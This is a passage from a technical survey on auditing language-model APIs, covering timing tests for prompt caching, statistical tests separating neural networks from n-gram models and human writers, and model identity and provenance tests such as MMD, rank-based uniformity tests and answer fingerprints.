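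Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a timing test for prompt caching. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, some new and some that repeated all or most of a prompt they had just sent, and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 timings of each kind, with a false positive rate of one in 100 million. In September and October 2024, they detected prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers. They expect that testers could easily adapt the method to detect stored responses.

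Timing can miss a cache, though. Gu and colleagues' method did little better than chance on very short prompts. They also found no timing difference at DeepSeek, even though its usage figures confirmed that the cache was working. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found the same at OpenAI. At another provider, Groq, prompts that used the cache took longer on average, 0.77 seconds compared with 0.46 for those that didn't.

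The gap is larger when a cache skips the model completely. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran a semantic cache in front of three open models. Stored replies arrived 70 to 450 milliseconds sooner than new ones, depending on the model, and timing alone separated the two almost perfectly.

Checking response times as well as repeats reduces false alarms from models that favour one reply. Of the 2,040 cases in which a model always gave the same answer, Bruckner found only 14 where the typical response time was less than half that model's norm. None of the 14 was close to instant, so he attributes them to ordinary variation in server load.

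A provider can defeat the timing test by waiting before it sends a stored reply. Yan and Zhang propose such delays to protect users' privacy, since fast replies can reveal what other people have asked. With their defence in place, timing distinguished stored replies from new ones no better than guessing. The delay doesn't change the text, so a tester can still count repeats.

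## Telling networks from word-count models and people by their text

Counting repeats doesn't expose an n-gram model, because the model composes new text each time. Its weakness is that it uses only the most recent tokens. With a window of five tokens, for example, it ignores everything earlier in the prompt.

### Changing a token outside the window

To exploit this, the tester writes a prompt of a few hundred tokens that opens with "The letter was from her brother" and ends with "She put it down and wondered what to say to". The tester sends it several times to see how much the logprobs vary on their own, then changes "brother" to "sister" and sends it again. If a network is producing the output, "him" should become less likely and "her" more likely. The change can't affect the five-token model's probabilities, because the word lies outside its window.

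This test needs only the top few logprobs and no reference sample. A shift clearly larger than the normal variation refutes the null hypothesis that the system's window is too short to reach the changed word. The tester can measure how far back the system's memory goes by moving the word further from the end of the text.

A tester who sees only text can put a random five-digit number at the start of a prompt, add 300 words of unrelated text and then ask for the number. A model whose window is too short to include the number has to guess, with a 1 in 90,000 chance of being right.

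A correct answer rules out a system with a short context window but not much else. A person would remember the number, and a script could search the prompt for it. An n-gram model can also have a cache that raises the probability of words used earlier in the conversation. The cache wouldn't help with the letter, though, because the prompt changes "brother" while the tester watches the probabilities of "him" and "her".

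Liu and colleagues' count-based model has no fixed window, but if the tester writes new filler, the model can usually match only a few tokens in a row to its text collection.

Networks use text from much further back than n-gram models do. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) gave four open models passages of human writing and measured how well they predicted the next token as the preceding text grew longer. On ordinary web pages, the predictions were still improving at about 10,000 characters, though on poetry they levelled off much earlier. An n-gram model's predictions stop improving once the text fills its window, and a five-token window holds about 24 characters.

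### How correlations fade with distance

Sometimes a tester has only a transcript and can't choose the prompts. The text itself may still show whether its author had a short memory. One measure is the mutual information between two symbols a fixed distance apart, which is the number of bits that knowing one symbol saves in guessing the other:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols a and b. If the two positions are independent, P(a, b) equals P(a) P(b), so every logarithm is zero.

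A Markov chain is a process whose next symbol depends only on the current one. Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved that the mutual information between two symbols in such a chain falls exponentially with the distance between them, under two mild conditions: every symbol must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not run in a fixed cycle.

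A chain with two symbols, A and B, shows why. Suppose it repeats the current symbol 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time. After τ steps, it is on the symbol where it started with probability

(1 + 0.8^τ) / 2

The probability approaches 1/2 as the chain forgets its starting point. The 0.8 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's table of transition probabilities. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the long-run frequencies of the symbols. A chain with more symbols works the same way:

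P(b after τ steps, starting from a) ≈ μ_b + A_ab λ^τ

Here μ_b is the long-run frequency of b, A_ab is a constant and λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, which is below 1 in size. The positive and negative departures from μ_b cancel to first order, so the mutual information depends on their squares and shrinks as λ^(2τ). (Lin and Tegmark equate it at long distances with a simpler quantity that is actually twice as large, but the rate of decay is the same.)

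The table compares the two-symbol chain with a power law that starts at the same value.

| Distance | Two-symbol chain (bits) | Power law with exponent 0.12 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^−20 | 0.31 |

Scheibner and colleagues measured the exponent of 0.12 in a large collection of web pages. The mutual information between characters dropped steeply over the first five to ten characters of separation, but a small remainder followed the power law out to thousands of characters. In Wikipedia articles, the remainder was smaller and fell faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

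### What the theorem leaves open

An n-gram model is also a Markov chain if each run of n − 1 tokens counts as one state. With smoothing, any token can follow any other, so the model meets both conditions and its correlations must eventually decay exponentially.

They can take a long time to do so, because the theorem doesn't limit how close λ can be to 1. If the two-symbol chain switches once every 2,000 steps on average, λ is 0.999 and the mutual information is still 0.10 bits at a distance of 1,000. An n-gram model trained on both English and French could behave like this if it rarely switched languages.

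A word-count model with a long enough window can also produce correlations that decay slowly. Lin and Tegmark acknowledge this, but calculate that remembering 1,000 symbols from a four-symbol alphabet takes a table of about 10^602 entries. A transformer doesn't need to store such a table, but the theorem still applies if it generates text from a sliding window of fixed length. It is then formally a Markov chain with one state for every possible window, so its correlations must also fade exponentially at some distance beyond the window.

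Power-law decay doesn't require a network either. Lin and Tegmark describe a simple grammar that replaces one symbol with several, then each of those with several more, and so on. Two symbols far apart in the finished text are linked through a common ancestor, and the number of steps up to that ancestor grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. Their dependence decays exponentially with the number of steps, so it decays as a power law with distance.

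*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports power-law correlations in artificial languages built on fixed trees. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) finds that a grammar with random rules reproduces how language models' predictions improve with more context. A program that wrote from such a grammar could therefore look like a network by this measure, even if its text made no sense.

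The decay of mutual information with distance is also difficult to measure. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, reproduced Lin and Tegmark's power law on their Wikipedia file but pointed out that the file was full of markup, which has a strict grammar. In Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal*, the mutual information fell exponentially and levelled off after about ten characters. They attributed the levelling-off to rare pairs of characters, which make the estimate unreliable.

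Scheibner and colleagues avoided that problem by using about a billion pairs. They expect the error to be roughly the square of the alphabet size divided by the number of pairs. With their 93 characters, reducing the error to 0.0001 bits takes about 86 million pairs. A tester would need about 18 million tokens of output to get that many pairs, so the mutual information is of little use on an ordinary transcript.

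### Laws that survive shuffling

Other statistics need less text. Zipf's law is that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Heaps' law is that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. With an exponent of 1/2, a text has to be four times as long to contain twice as many different words.

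Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward, on four million characters of Shakespeare. The text it generated followed Zipf's law almost exactly as the original did. It also followed Heaps' law, though its vocabulary grew slightly too fast. They remark that Markov models can't reproduce these properties.

In *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network and six Markov models on 24 million characters of Dickens. Each Markov model predicted the next character from a fixed number of preceding ones, between 2 and 12. All six produced text with a Zipf exponent close to that of the original, and that number made little difference.

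Neither law depends on the order of the words, so a program that draws words at random from *Bleak House* follows Zipf's law about as well as the novel does.

Even random typing roughly follows Zipf's law. Suppose a typist hits the space bar a fifth of the time and otherwise picks one of 26 letters at random. Each extra letter makes a particular word less likely by a constant factor and multiplies the number of possible words by 26, which together give a power law with an exponent of about 1.07. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compared random typing with ten English texts of the same lengths and found that vocabulary size alone was enough to tell them apart. Such a check can't expose an n-gram model that has learned real words.

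Measures that depend on word order do better. Lippi and colleagues replaced every character with its frequency rank and kept a running total of each rank's difference from the average. They then split this total into stretches of L characters and measured how much it fluctuated around a straight line fitted to each. The fluctuation grows as the square root of L in shuffled text, and faster in text with long-range correlations. Over stretches of 100 to 10,000 characters, text from all six Markov models behaved almost exactly like shuffled Dickens. The network's text came close to the real Dickens at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.

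This is the most useful of these early results to a tester, but it doesn't hold for every network. When Lippi and colleagues trained another version of their network with errors passed back only 10 characters instead of 100, its long-range correlations dropped sharply at temperatures of 0.7 and above. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii measured the spacing of rare words and found no long-range correlation in their network's text, although Shakespeare's showed it over distances of up to 1,000. Their network was smaller than Lippi's and had less training text, and they used a different measure. Text without long-range correlations can therefore come from a weak network as well as from an n-gram model.

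### Newer models and temperature

Temperature strongly affects the same statistics in current designs. In *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* at a range of temperatures. He represented each word as a vector and measured how similar the vectors were for words increasingly far apart in the text.

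At low temperatures the text fell into loops, such as an endless series of creatures "in the act of devouring" a man, a whale or a ship. At high temperatures it turned into gibberish, with correlations that faded exponentially. The correlations followed a power law only at temperatures between about 0.7 and 1, and only over distances of up to about 2,000 words. A tester who measured at longer distances, or who tested a service with a badly chosen temperature, could mistake a genuine transformer for a Markov chain.

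In *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (2025), Mikhaylovskiy found that the word-frequency laws also depend on temperature, holding for language models only within a narrow range that differs from model to model.

Larger commercial models write long, coherent text that still differs statistically from novels. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, compared stories from four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, with human books of matching length. Each group had 100 texts, and the GPT-5 stories averaged about 600,000 characters.

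The method counts repeated blocks of characters. "Banana", for example, contains five blocks of length two (ba, an, na, an, na), three of them different and two repeats. From the counts for every block length, Tanaka-Ishii estimated an exponent for how quickly the number of distinguishable blocks grows as the blocks get longer. A higher exponent means the text reuses its earlier phrases less.

The average exponent for human books barely changed with their length, while the models' exponents rose steadily from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The exponents for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were well above the human values. The difference between the averages was highly statistically significant, but a tester might still be unable to classify a single book reliably, particularly since the human books varied widely. A type test also can't rely on one fixed exponent, because the exponent depends on which network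 wrote the text.

### One curve for six models

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, do propose a shared target. They report that text from six production models follows a single law and offer it as a "real-time verification primitive". The law is a version of Zipf's that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot derived in the 1950s:

f(r) = C / (r + q)^s

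f(r) is the frequency of the token at rank r in a body of finished text, not its probability after one prompt. C sets the scale, s sets the steepness, and the shift q flattens the top of the curve. With q = 0 and s = 1, the formula is Zipf's law, and the top token is ten times as common as the tenth.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin gave each model the same 100 prompts, 20 each from news, biomedicine, law, code and social media. They collected between 77,000 and 236,000 tokens per model and split all the text with the same tokenizer. They then fitted the curve to each model's output, in each field and overall. Of the 36 fits, 34 had an R² above 0.94, and the lowest was 0.909. The formula with q did better than plain Zipf in 35 of the 36.

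| Model | q | s | R² | Top token compared with the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.69 | 1.03 | 0.956 | 3.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.13 | 1.02 | 0.966 | 3.3 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.89 | 0.97 | 0.967 | 3.2 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.968 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.961 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral Large | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.972 | 4.4 times |

The last column follows from the fitted values. The paper counts five independent vendors, although the six models come from six companies.

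They propose two main uses. One is to score each passage for words that are unusually prominent compared with a reference table, as a quick first check for invented names and similar errors. This check scored 0.585 on a benchmark of faulty summaries, where 0.5 is chance. The other is to use q and s as a fingerprint that could reveal whether a provider has secretly switched models.

### Who else follows the curve

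According to the paper, human text follows the same law as the models' text, so a text's fit to that law cannot confirm that a network wrote it. The paper's tables cover only the six models and give no human or Markov values for comparison. The reference table for the scoring method comes from Wikipedia, which people wrote.

Shuffling all of GPT-5.1's tokens leaves every frequency the same, so q, s and R² don't change. The curve therefore can't distinguish GPT-5.1 from a program that outputs the same tokens in random order. Lippi and colleagues' Markov texts are further evidence that a word-count model would pass this kind of test, at least for the closely related Zipf's law.

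Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin cite a theorem that partly explains the good fit. Any large sample of independent draws, once ranked, follows a curve of this form over a limited range of ranks. They argue that their result goes further because language-model tokens aren't independent and one curve fits the whole range. Both points are fair, but neither distinguishes networks from people or n-gram models, whose words aren't independent either.

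Studies comparing human and model text find that their word-frequency curves have the same general form, with small differences. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) fitted separate slopes for common and rarer words in nine collections. Model text had a flatter slope than human text for common words in eight collections and a steeper slope for rarer words in all nine. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that the curves look very similar for single words but differ more for longer phrases.

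Vocabulary growth doesn't differ in a consistent direction between generated and human text. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) used an early family of open models to imitate medical abstracts and found that vocabulary grew faster in the imitations than in the human originals. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii (2025), in *Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts*, found a significantly smaller vocabulary in generated essays than in human ones.

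Using q as a fingerprint is more plausible, but this tests a model's identity. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin report that q varies between models by more than ten times its random error. That is true of the full range, from 1.63 to 3.69, but Claude and Mistral differ by only 0.11. Each value typically has a random error between 0.03 and 0.10, so q may not reliably distinguish models that close together.

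The subject matter also changes the curve more than the model does. GPT-5.1's news text was closer to Qwen's news text than to GPT-5.1's own code, and q ranged from 0.04 to 5.81 across the separate fields. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompts, as it does for the slope of a rank plot. Reply length may matter too, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini had much higher output limits than the other four models and also the two highest values of q. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin leave a full study of the fingerprint's error rates to future work.

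### How often simple rules predict a transformer

A transformer and an n-gram model can also look alike in their individual predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories and checked how often its top prediction agreed with n-gram counts from the same stories.

Nguyen's rules use up to seven tokens of context. Each rule keeps some of those tokens, ignores others and treats the rest as wildcards. After "Roxy loved to", for instance, one rule might count what followed "loved to" with any name in front. With seven tokens there are 378 rules. The rule closest to the transformer's distribution had the same top token for 79% of the predictions, compared with 68% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

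These percentages overstate how well an n-gram model could imitate the transformer, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each prediction after seeing the transformer's answer. A working substitute would have to choose its rule without seeing that answer. The one ready-made model in the comparison, which uses the longest context it can find in the training text, matched the transformer's prediction 56.7% of the time.

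A tester with a reference copy of the transformer could still expose the word-count model quickly. If agreement at each position were independent, the word-count model would match the transformer's top prediction ten times in a row only about 0.3% of the time. Without a reference copy, predicting the next word of an ordinary sentence is a poor test because both systems will often give the same answer.

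The resemblance also depends on training. At first, the transformer's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven. A poorly trained network may therefore be harder to tell from a short-window model than a well-trained one is.

### A person at the keyboard

A person passes the window test and also produces text with human statistics. To detect a person, a tester can score the text with a second language model, which calculates the logprob of each token given the tokens before it. Text from a language model tends to have a higher average logprob than human text because it consists of likelier tokens.

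The toy network from earlier shows how much text this needs. When the network writes at T = 1, the average logprob of its tokens is −0.83. Suppose a person in the same situation picks "mat" half the time, "floor" 30% of the time and "roof" 20% of the time. The network assigns the person's words an average logprob of −1.11. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of mistaking the network for a person, they can detect the person only about half the time with 20 tokens, but about 98% of the time with 100.

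Real detection is harder because the tester rarely has the right scoring model and people don't choose words with fixed probabilities. The gap may also be smaller than in the toy example. When Scheibner and colleagues scored human text with long contexts, it was about as surprising, on average, under three of their four models as words sampled from those models at T = 1 would have been. In the toy example, both authors would then average −0.83, and no amount of text could separate them by their averages. Under the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, the human text was more surprising than the model's own samples would have been.

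Sampling settings can widen the gap again. At T = 0.5 the toy network samples likely tokens more often, and the average logprob of its output under the T = 1 probabilities rises to −0.56. Top_p trimming has a similar effect. A detector can therefore work well on a service that uses a low temperature or top_p but fail on the same model at a higher temperature.

The error rate also depends on who is writing and about what. A support worker who follows a phrase book writes very predictable text and may look like a model, and a model that imitates an eccentric poet may look like a person. The right cutoff depends on which error matters more. A teacher who checks essays wants to avoid falsely accusing students of using AI, so the teacher limits how often the detector mistakes human text for a model's. Someone testing an AI service has to limit how often the detector mistakes a model's text for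 a person's, and a cutoff chosen for essays won't do that.

Some detectors use other features. Wang, Ding and He (2026), in *Ranking Human and LLM Texts Using Locality Statistics*, adapt a measure of how computer programs reuse memory to study how tokens recur in a text. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025) found that human writing varies more than model writing across a range of linguistic features, and that newer models' texts vary by similar amounts. This difference in variation is more useful to a tester with many replies than to one with a single transcript.

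Speed is a simpler clue. A service that composes a relevant 1,000-word reply in 20 seconds produces 3,000 words a minute, 15 times the rate of speech that Shieber assumed. Nobody types that fast, so if the request was new, a person can't have written the reply unaided. A slow reply is only weak evidence of a human writer, because a network may be reasoning or waiting for a free server.

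## Why knowing the type does not identify the model

If a service has passed every test so far, the tester can be fairly sure that a neural network is answering. But a customer who paid for a particular network still doesn't know whether that network is running.

### Three networks and a table

Let P be the system's response distributions, one for each possible prompt. A type test checks whether P belongs to a class, and an identity test checks whether P equals P₀, the distributions of one named model. If the named model is a network, failing a sound type test is strong evidence that the system is not that model. Passing doesn't identify the system as that model, because the other networks in the class should pass too.

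Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on any two candidates, A and B:

odds of A against B after a pass = odds before × P(pass if A) / P(pass if B)

If A and B pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds between them do not change. For example, suppose the tester considers three networks, each with a probability of 0.2, and a lookup table with a probability of 0.4. Each network passes 95% of the time and the table passes 1% of the time. The overall chance of a pass is 3 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.574. Dividing each candidate's share by this total gives its new probability.

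| Candidate | Before | Pass rate | Before × pass rate | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| Network B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| Network C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| Lookup table | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

One pass nearly rules out the table, but the three networks remain equally likely. Further independent passes can't raise any network's probability above one third. If the tester had initially thought A four times as likely as B, perhaps because the provider said so, A would still be exactly four times as likely afterwards.

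Networks won't have identical pass rates, but small differences do little to identify the model. If A passed 95% of the time and B 90%, a pass would multiply the odds in A's favour by only 1.06. Similarly, a rank-plot slope of 1.6 would barely favour any of the ten models that Narashiman and colleagues measured over the others, because their slopes overlap heavily.

### Measurements that narrow the class

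A measurement changes the odds between two networks only if they tend to give different results. Suppose networks A and B have a hidden size of 4,096 and network C has 8,192. If the rank test gives 4,096, it rules out C, and the probabilities of A and B rise to about 0.5 each. Among real models, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 7B both have a hidden size of 4,096, and ordinary extra training would not change that size.

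The number of tokens that a service bills for a prompt is an easier measurement of the same kind, because models split text into tokens differently. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, sent three short messages to models on OpenRouter. Gemma 4 31B's providers billed them as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, while Llama 4 Maverick's billed 15, 40 and 21, so the counts separate these two models. But Mistral's own API billed 21, 45 and 26 tokens for both Mistral Small 3.2 and a later release, Mistral Small 2603. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) adds that models in the same family can have different counts. The counts also include the tokens in any hidden instructions from the provider.

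Combining several such measurements may rule out all but one candidate on the tester's list, but the tester has to know what value each candidate should give. An identity test therefore needs a reference, usually a local copy for an open model and the developer's own API for a closed one.

### Comparing two samples of text

With a reference available, the tester can compare its text directly with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar answers are within each sample with how similar they are between the samples:

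MMD = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between them

For one-token answers, similarity can be scored as 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The toy network gives "mat", "floor" and "roof" probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so two of its answers match 51.0% of the time. If a substitute gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, two of its answers match 38.0% of the time, and an answer from the network matches one from the substitute 42.4% of the time. The MMD is then 0.510 + 0.380 − 2 × 0.424 = 0.042. Two identical systems would have an MMD of zero, although an estimate from samples would vary around it.

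The main experiments used longer answers and followed these steps:

1. Take 25 random passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Have the reference and the other system each continue every passage ten times, for up to 50 tokens at T = 1. This gives 250 continuations per system.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same passage, count the positions at which both have the same token.
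4. Calculate the MMD from these counts.
5. Draw new pairs of samples from the reference alone 1,000 times and calculate the MMD for each. If fewer than 5% of these values are as high as the one from step 4, reject the claim that the systems are the same.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models with four kinds of alteration: a text watermark and storage at 4, 8 or 16 bits per number instead of 32. The median power to detect an alteration was 77.4%. Power was much lower for the 16-bit copies, but this matters little to most customers because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision.

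With enough samples, counting only exact matches between whole continuations would detect any difference. But 50-token continuations rarely repeat, for the reason behind the birthday test, so small samples may contain no matches. Comparing position by position avoids this problem but ignores how the tokens within an answer go together, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Simple algebra shows that the MMD in step 4 equals the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two systems' frequencies for that token at that position. A program that drew each position's token independently, with the right frequency for that prompt and position, would therefore have an MMD of zero even though it wrote gibberish.

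In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared each service with the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights and rejected it only if it differed from both. Eleven services failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but this doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. In the paper's printed examples, Perplexity's continuations vary less than the reference's, which a lower temperature could also cause.

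### One answer ranked against a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, so the tester can send ordinary requests without conspicuous repetition. The test also requires a local copy of the claimed model whose probabilities the tester can read.

1. Send 100 prompts to the service, once each, and collect 100 answers to every prompt from the local copy.
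2. Score every answer with the local copy. At each position, find the chosen token's rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens, and take the logarithm of that rank. The score is the average over the answer. An answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.27.
3. For each prompt, find the share of the local copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
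4. Check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere among the local copy's answers. A service that picks likely tokens too often has low scores, and its shares bunch towards 0. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

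ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest share. With 100 prompts, ω² is 0.0008 if the shares are perfectly even across the whole range, and about 8.3 if they are evenly spread over only the lower half. The 5% cutoff is about 0.46.

Zhu and colleagues measured power as the substitute's share of the answers varied from 0% to 100%, then averaged it over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1. A test that could not detect substitution would still score about 0.05, because it would reject 5% of the time by chance. Both tests in the table used 100 answers from the service.

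| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test did better on all the 4-bit copies, but neither test worked well on the 8-bit ones. The rank test also can't distinguish between answers that have the same score. For example, choosing the most likely token and then the second most likely scores the same as choosing them in the opposite order, so a substitute could swap the probabilities of those two answers without affecting the test.

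On real services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both rejected Llama 3.2 3B from the providers Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test rejected 19% of the time. They disagreed because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

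### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A tester can also store a short profile, or fingerprint, of each model and later compare services against it. Bruckner built fingerprints from the one-word answers described earlier, using ten tasks in four languages. He compared answer frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

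The tester accepts a model's claimed identity if the distance falls below a cutoff. Bruckner's test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors at the cutoff where the two error rates were equal. When the test used only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 requests, the error rate rose to 10.6%.

A 7.3% error rate produces many false alarms when substitution is rare. If 50 of 1,000 services ran a substitute, the test would flag about 46 of them but also 69 of the 950 honest services, so 60% of its flags would be wrong. The error rate would probably be higher for realistic swaps, because Bruckner's impostors were mostly unrelated models, whereas a dishonest provider might choose a smaller model from the same family.

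Parikh's fingerprints rely on questions such as "Name a smell" and a method very close to the Bayes example. Each candidate model m gets the score

Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

The sum runs over the service's answers. For each answer, n is the number of times model m gave it in its stored profile, N is the number of times m answered the question, and V is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. Suppose a service answers "petrichor", which network A said in six of its eight stored replies and network B in none of its eight, and V is 20. The fraction is 6.1/10 for A and 0.1/10 for B, so this answer multiplies the odds of A against B by 61. An answer that both networks gave equally often would leave the odds unchanged.

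With 40 such answers, Parikh picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. In October 2026 he checked 96 services on OpenRouter that offered 13 open models, and 92 matched the model they were listed as. One listed as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The service also billed exactly Gemma's token counts, and when asked its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The provider said it was running Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Three independent clues that all indicate Gemma are much stronger evidence of a swap than a test that only rejects the claimed model.

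A model's factual answers can also help identify it. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers recur. Their test detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of 16 genuine controls. With so few controls, the false positive rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The test also flagged 7 of 28 real services.

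### When the right model fails

An identity test compares outputs, which a provider can change without changing the model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested services that resell access to other companies' models, using five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests. They detected most swaps among 16 models, but they say that a test rejecting the claimed model can't show whether the provider swapped it or added hidden instructions, retrieval or tools.

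In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a provider added its own instructions to an unchanged model, the MMD test wrongly rejected the model 67% of the time and the rank test 53%. Their alternative test is based on which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email. Added instructions seldom affect that choice, and the false rejection rate fell to 7%. The tool test still distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 different models. The false rejection rates come from only five models, so they may not hold widely.

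In Parikh's audit, a service that claimed to run Kimi K2.5 gave answers that matched the older Kimi K2. When he switched off reasoning at other providers of Kimi K2.5, their answers also matched Kimi K2. The service could therefore have been running either Kimi K2.5 without reasoning or Kimi K2, and the fingerprint can't distinguish the two, no matter how many more samples are taken.

The reference can be uncertain as well. Mistral's own API for Mistral Small 3.2 was another mismatch in the audit, even though a tester would normally use it as the reference. Mistral may have been running a newer release under the old name, or the fixed 12-token addition to each prompt may have changed the answers. References also go out of date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes that most auditing methods need many official responses, which the tester has to collect again after every update.

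### Testing for a parent model

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a company built its model by further training someone else's. They measure how often the two models choose the same next token after random prompts. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test also compares the new model with a set of control models. They identify the suspected model as the parent only if the new model agrees with it significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

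For example, suppose a new model agrees with the suspected parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. With 1,000 prompts, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which is clear evidence of a difference. With 100 prompts, the same gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so the test would find no parent even if there is one.

Nikolić and colleagues' test achieved 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall on two collections of open models with 3,000 prompts. Precision is the share of declared parents that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test finds. More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test detects smaller similarities, some of which come from shared training data rather than descent.

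The controls matter as much as the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. A medical model's outputs will match those of another medical model more often than those of general-purpose models, so a tester who uses only general-purpose controls may wrongly conclude that two medical models share an origin.

Palmyra X5 comes from the company Writer, which presents it as in-house work and hasn't disclosed which base model, if any, it started from. Bruckner found it 0.141 from Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B, practically the same as the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh later found that each was the other's nearest match among his 94 models. The match makes a common origin plausible, but Parikh points out that it doesn't prove one was derived from the other. A model can also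 stop resembling the one it was derived from. Bruckner found that Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented descendant of Llama, answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama model.

### A network that matches no reference

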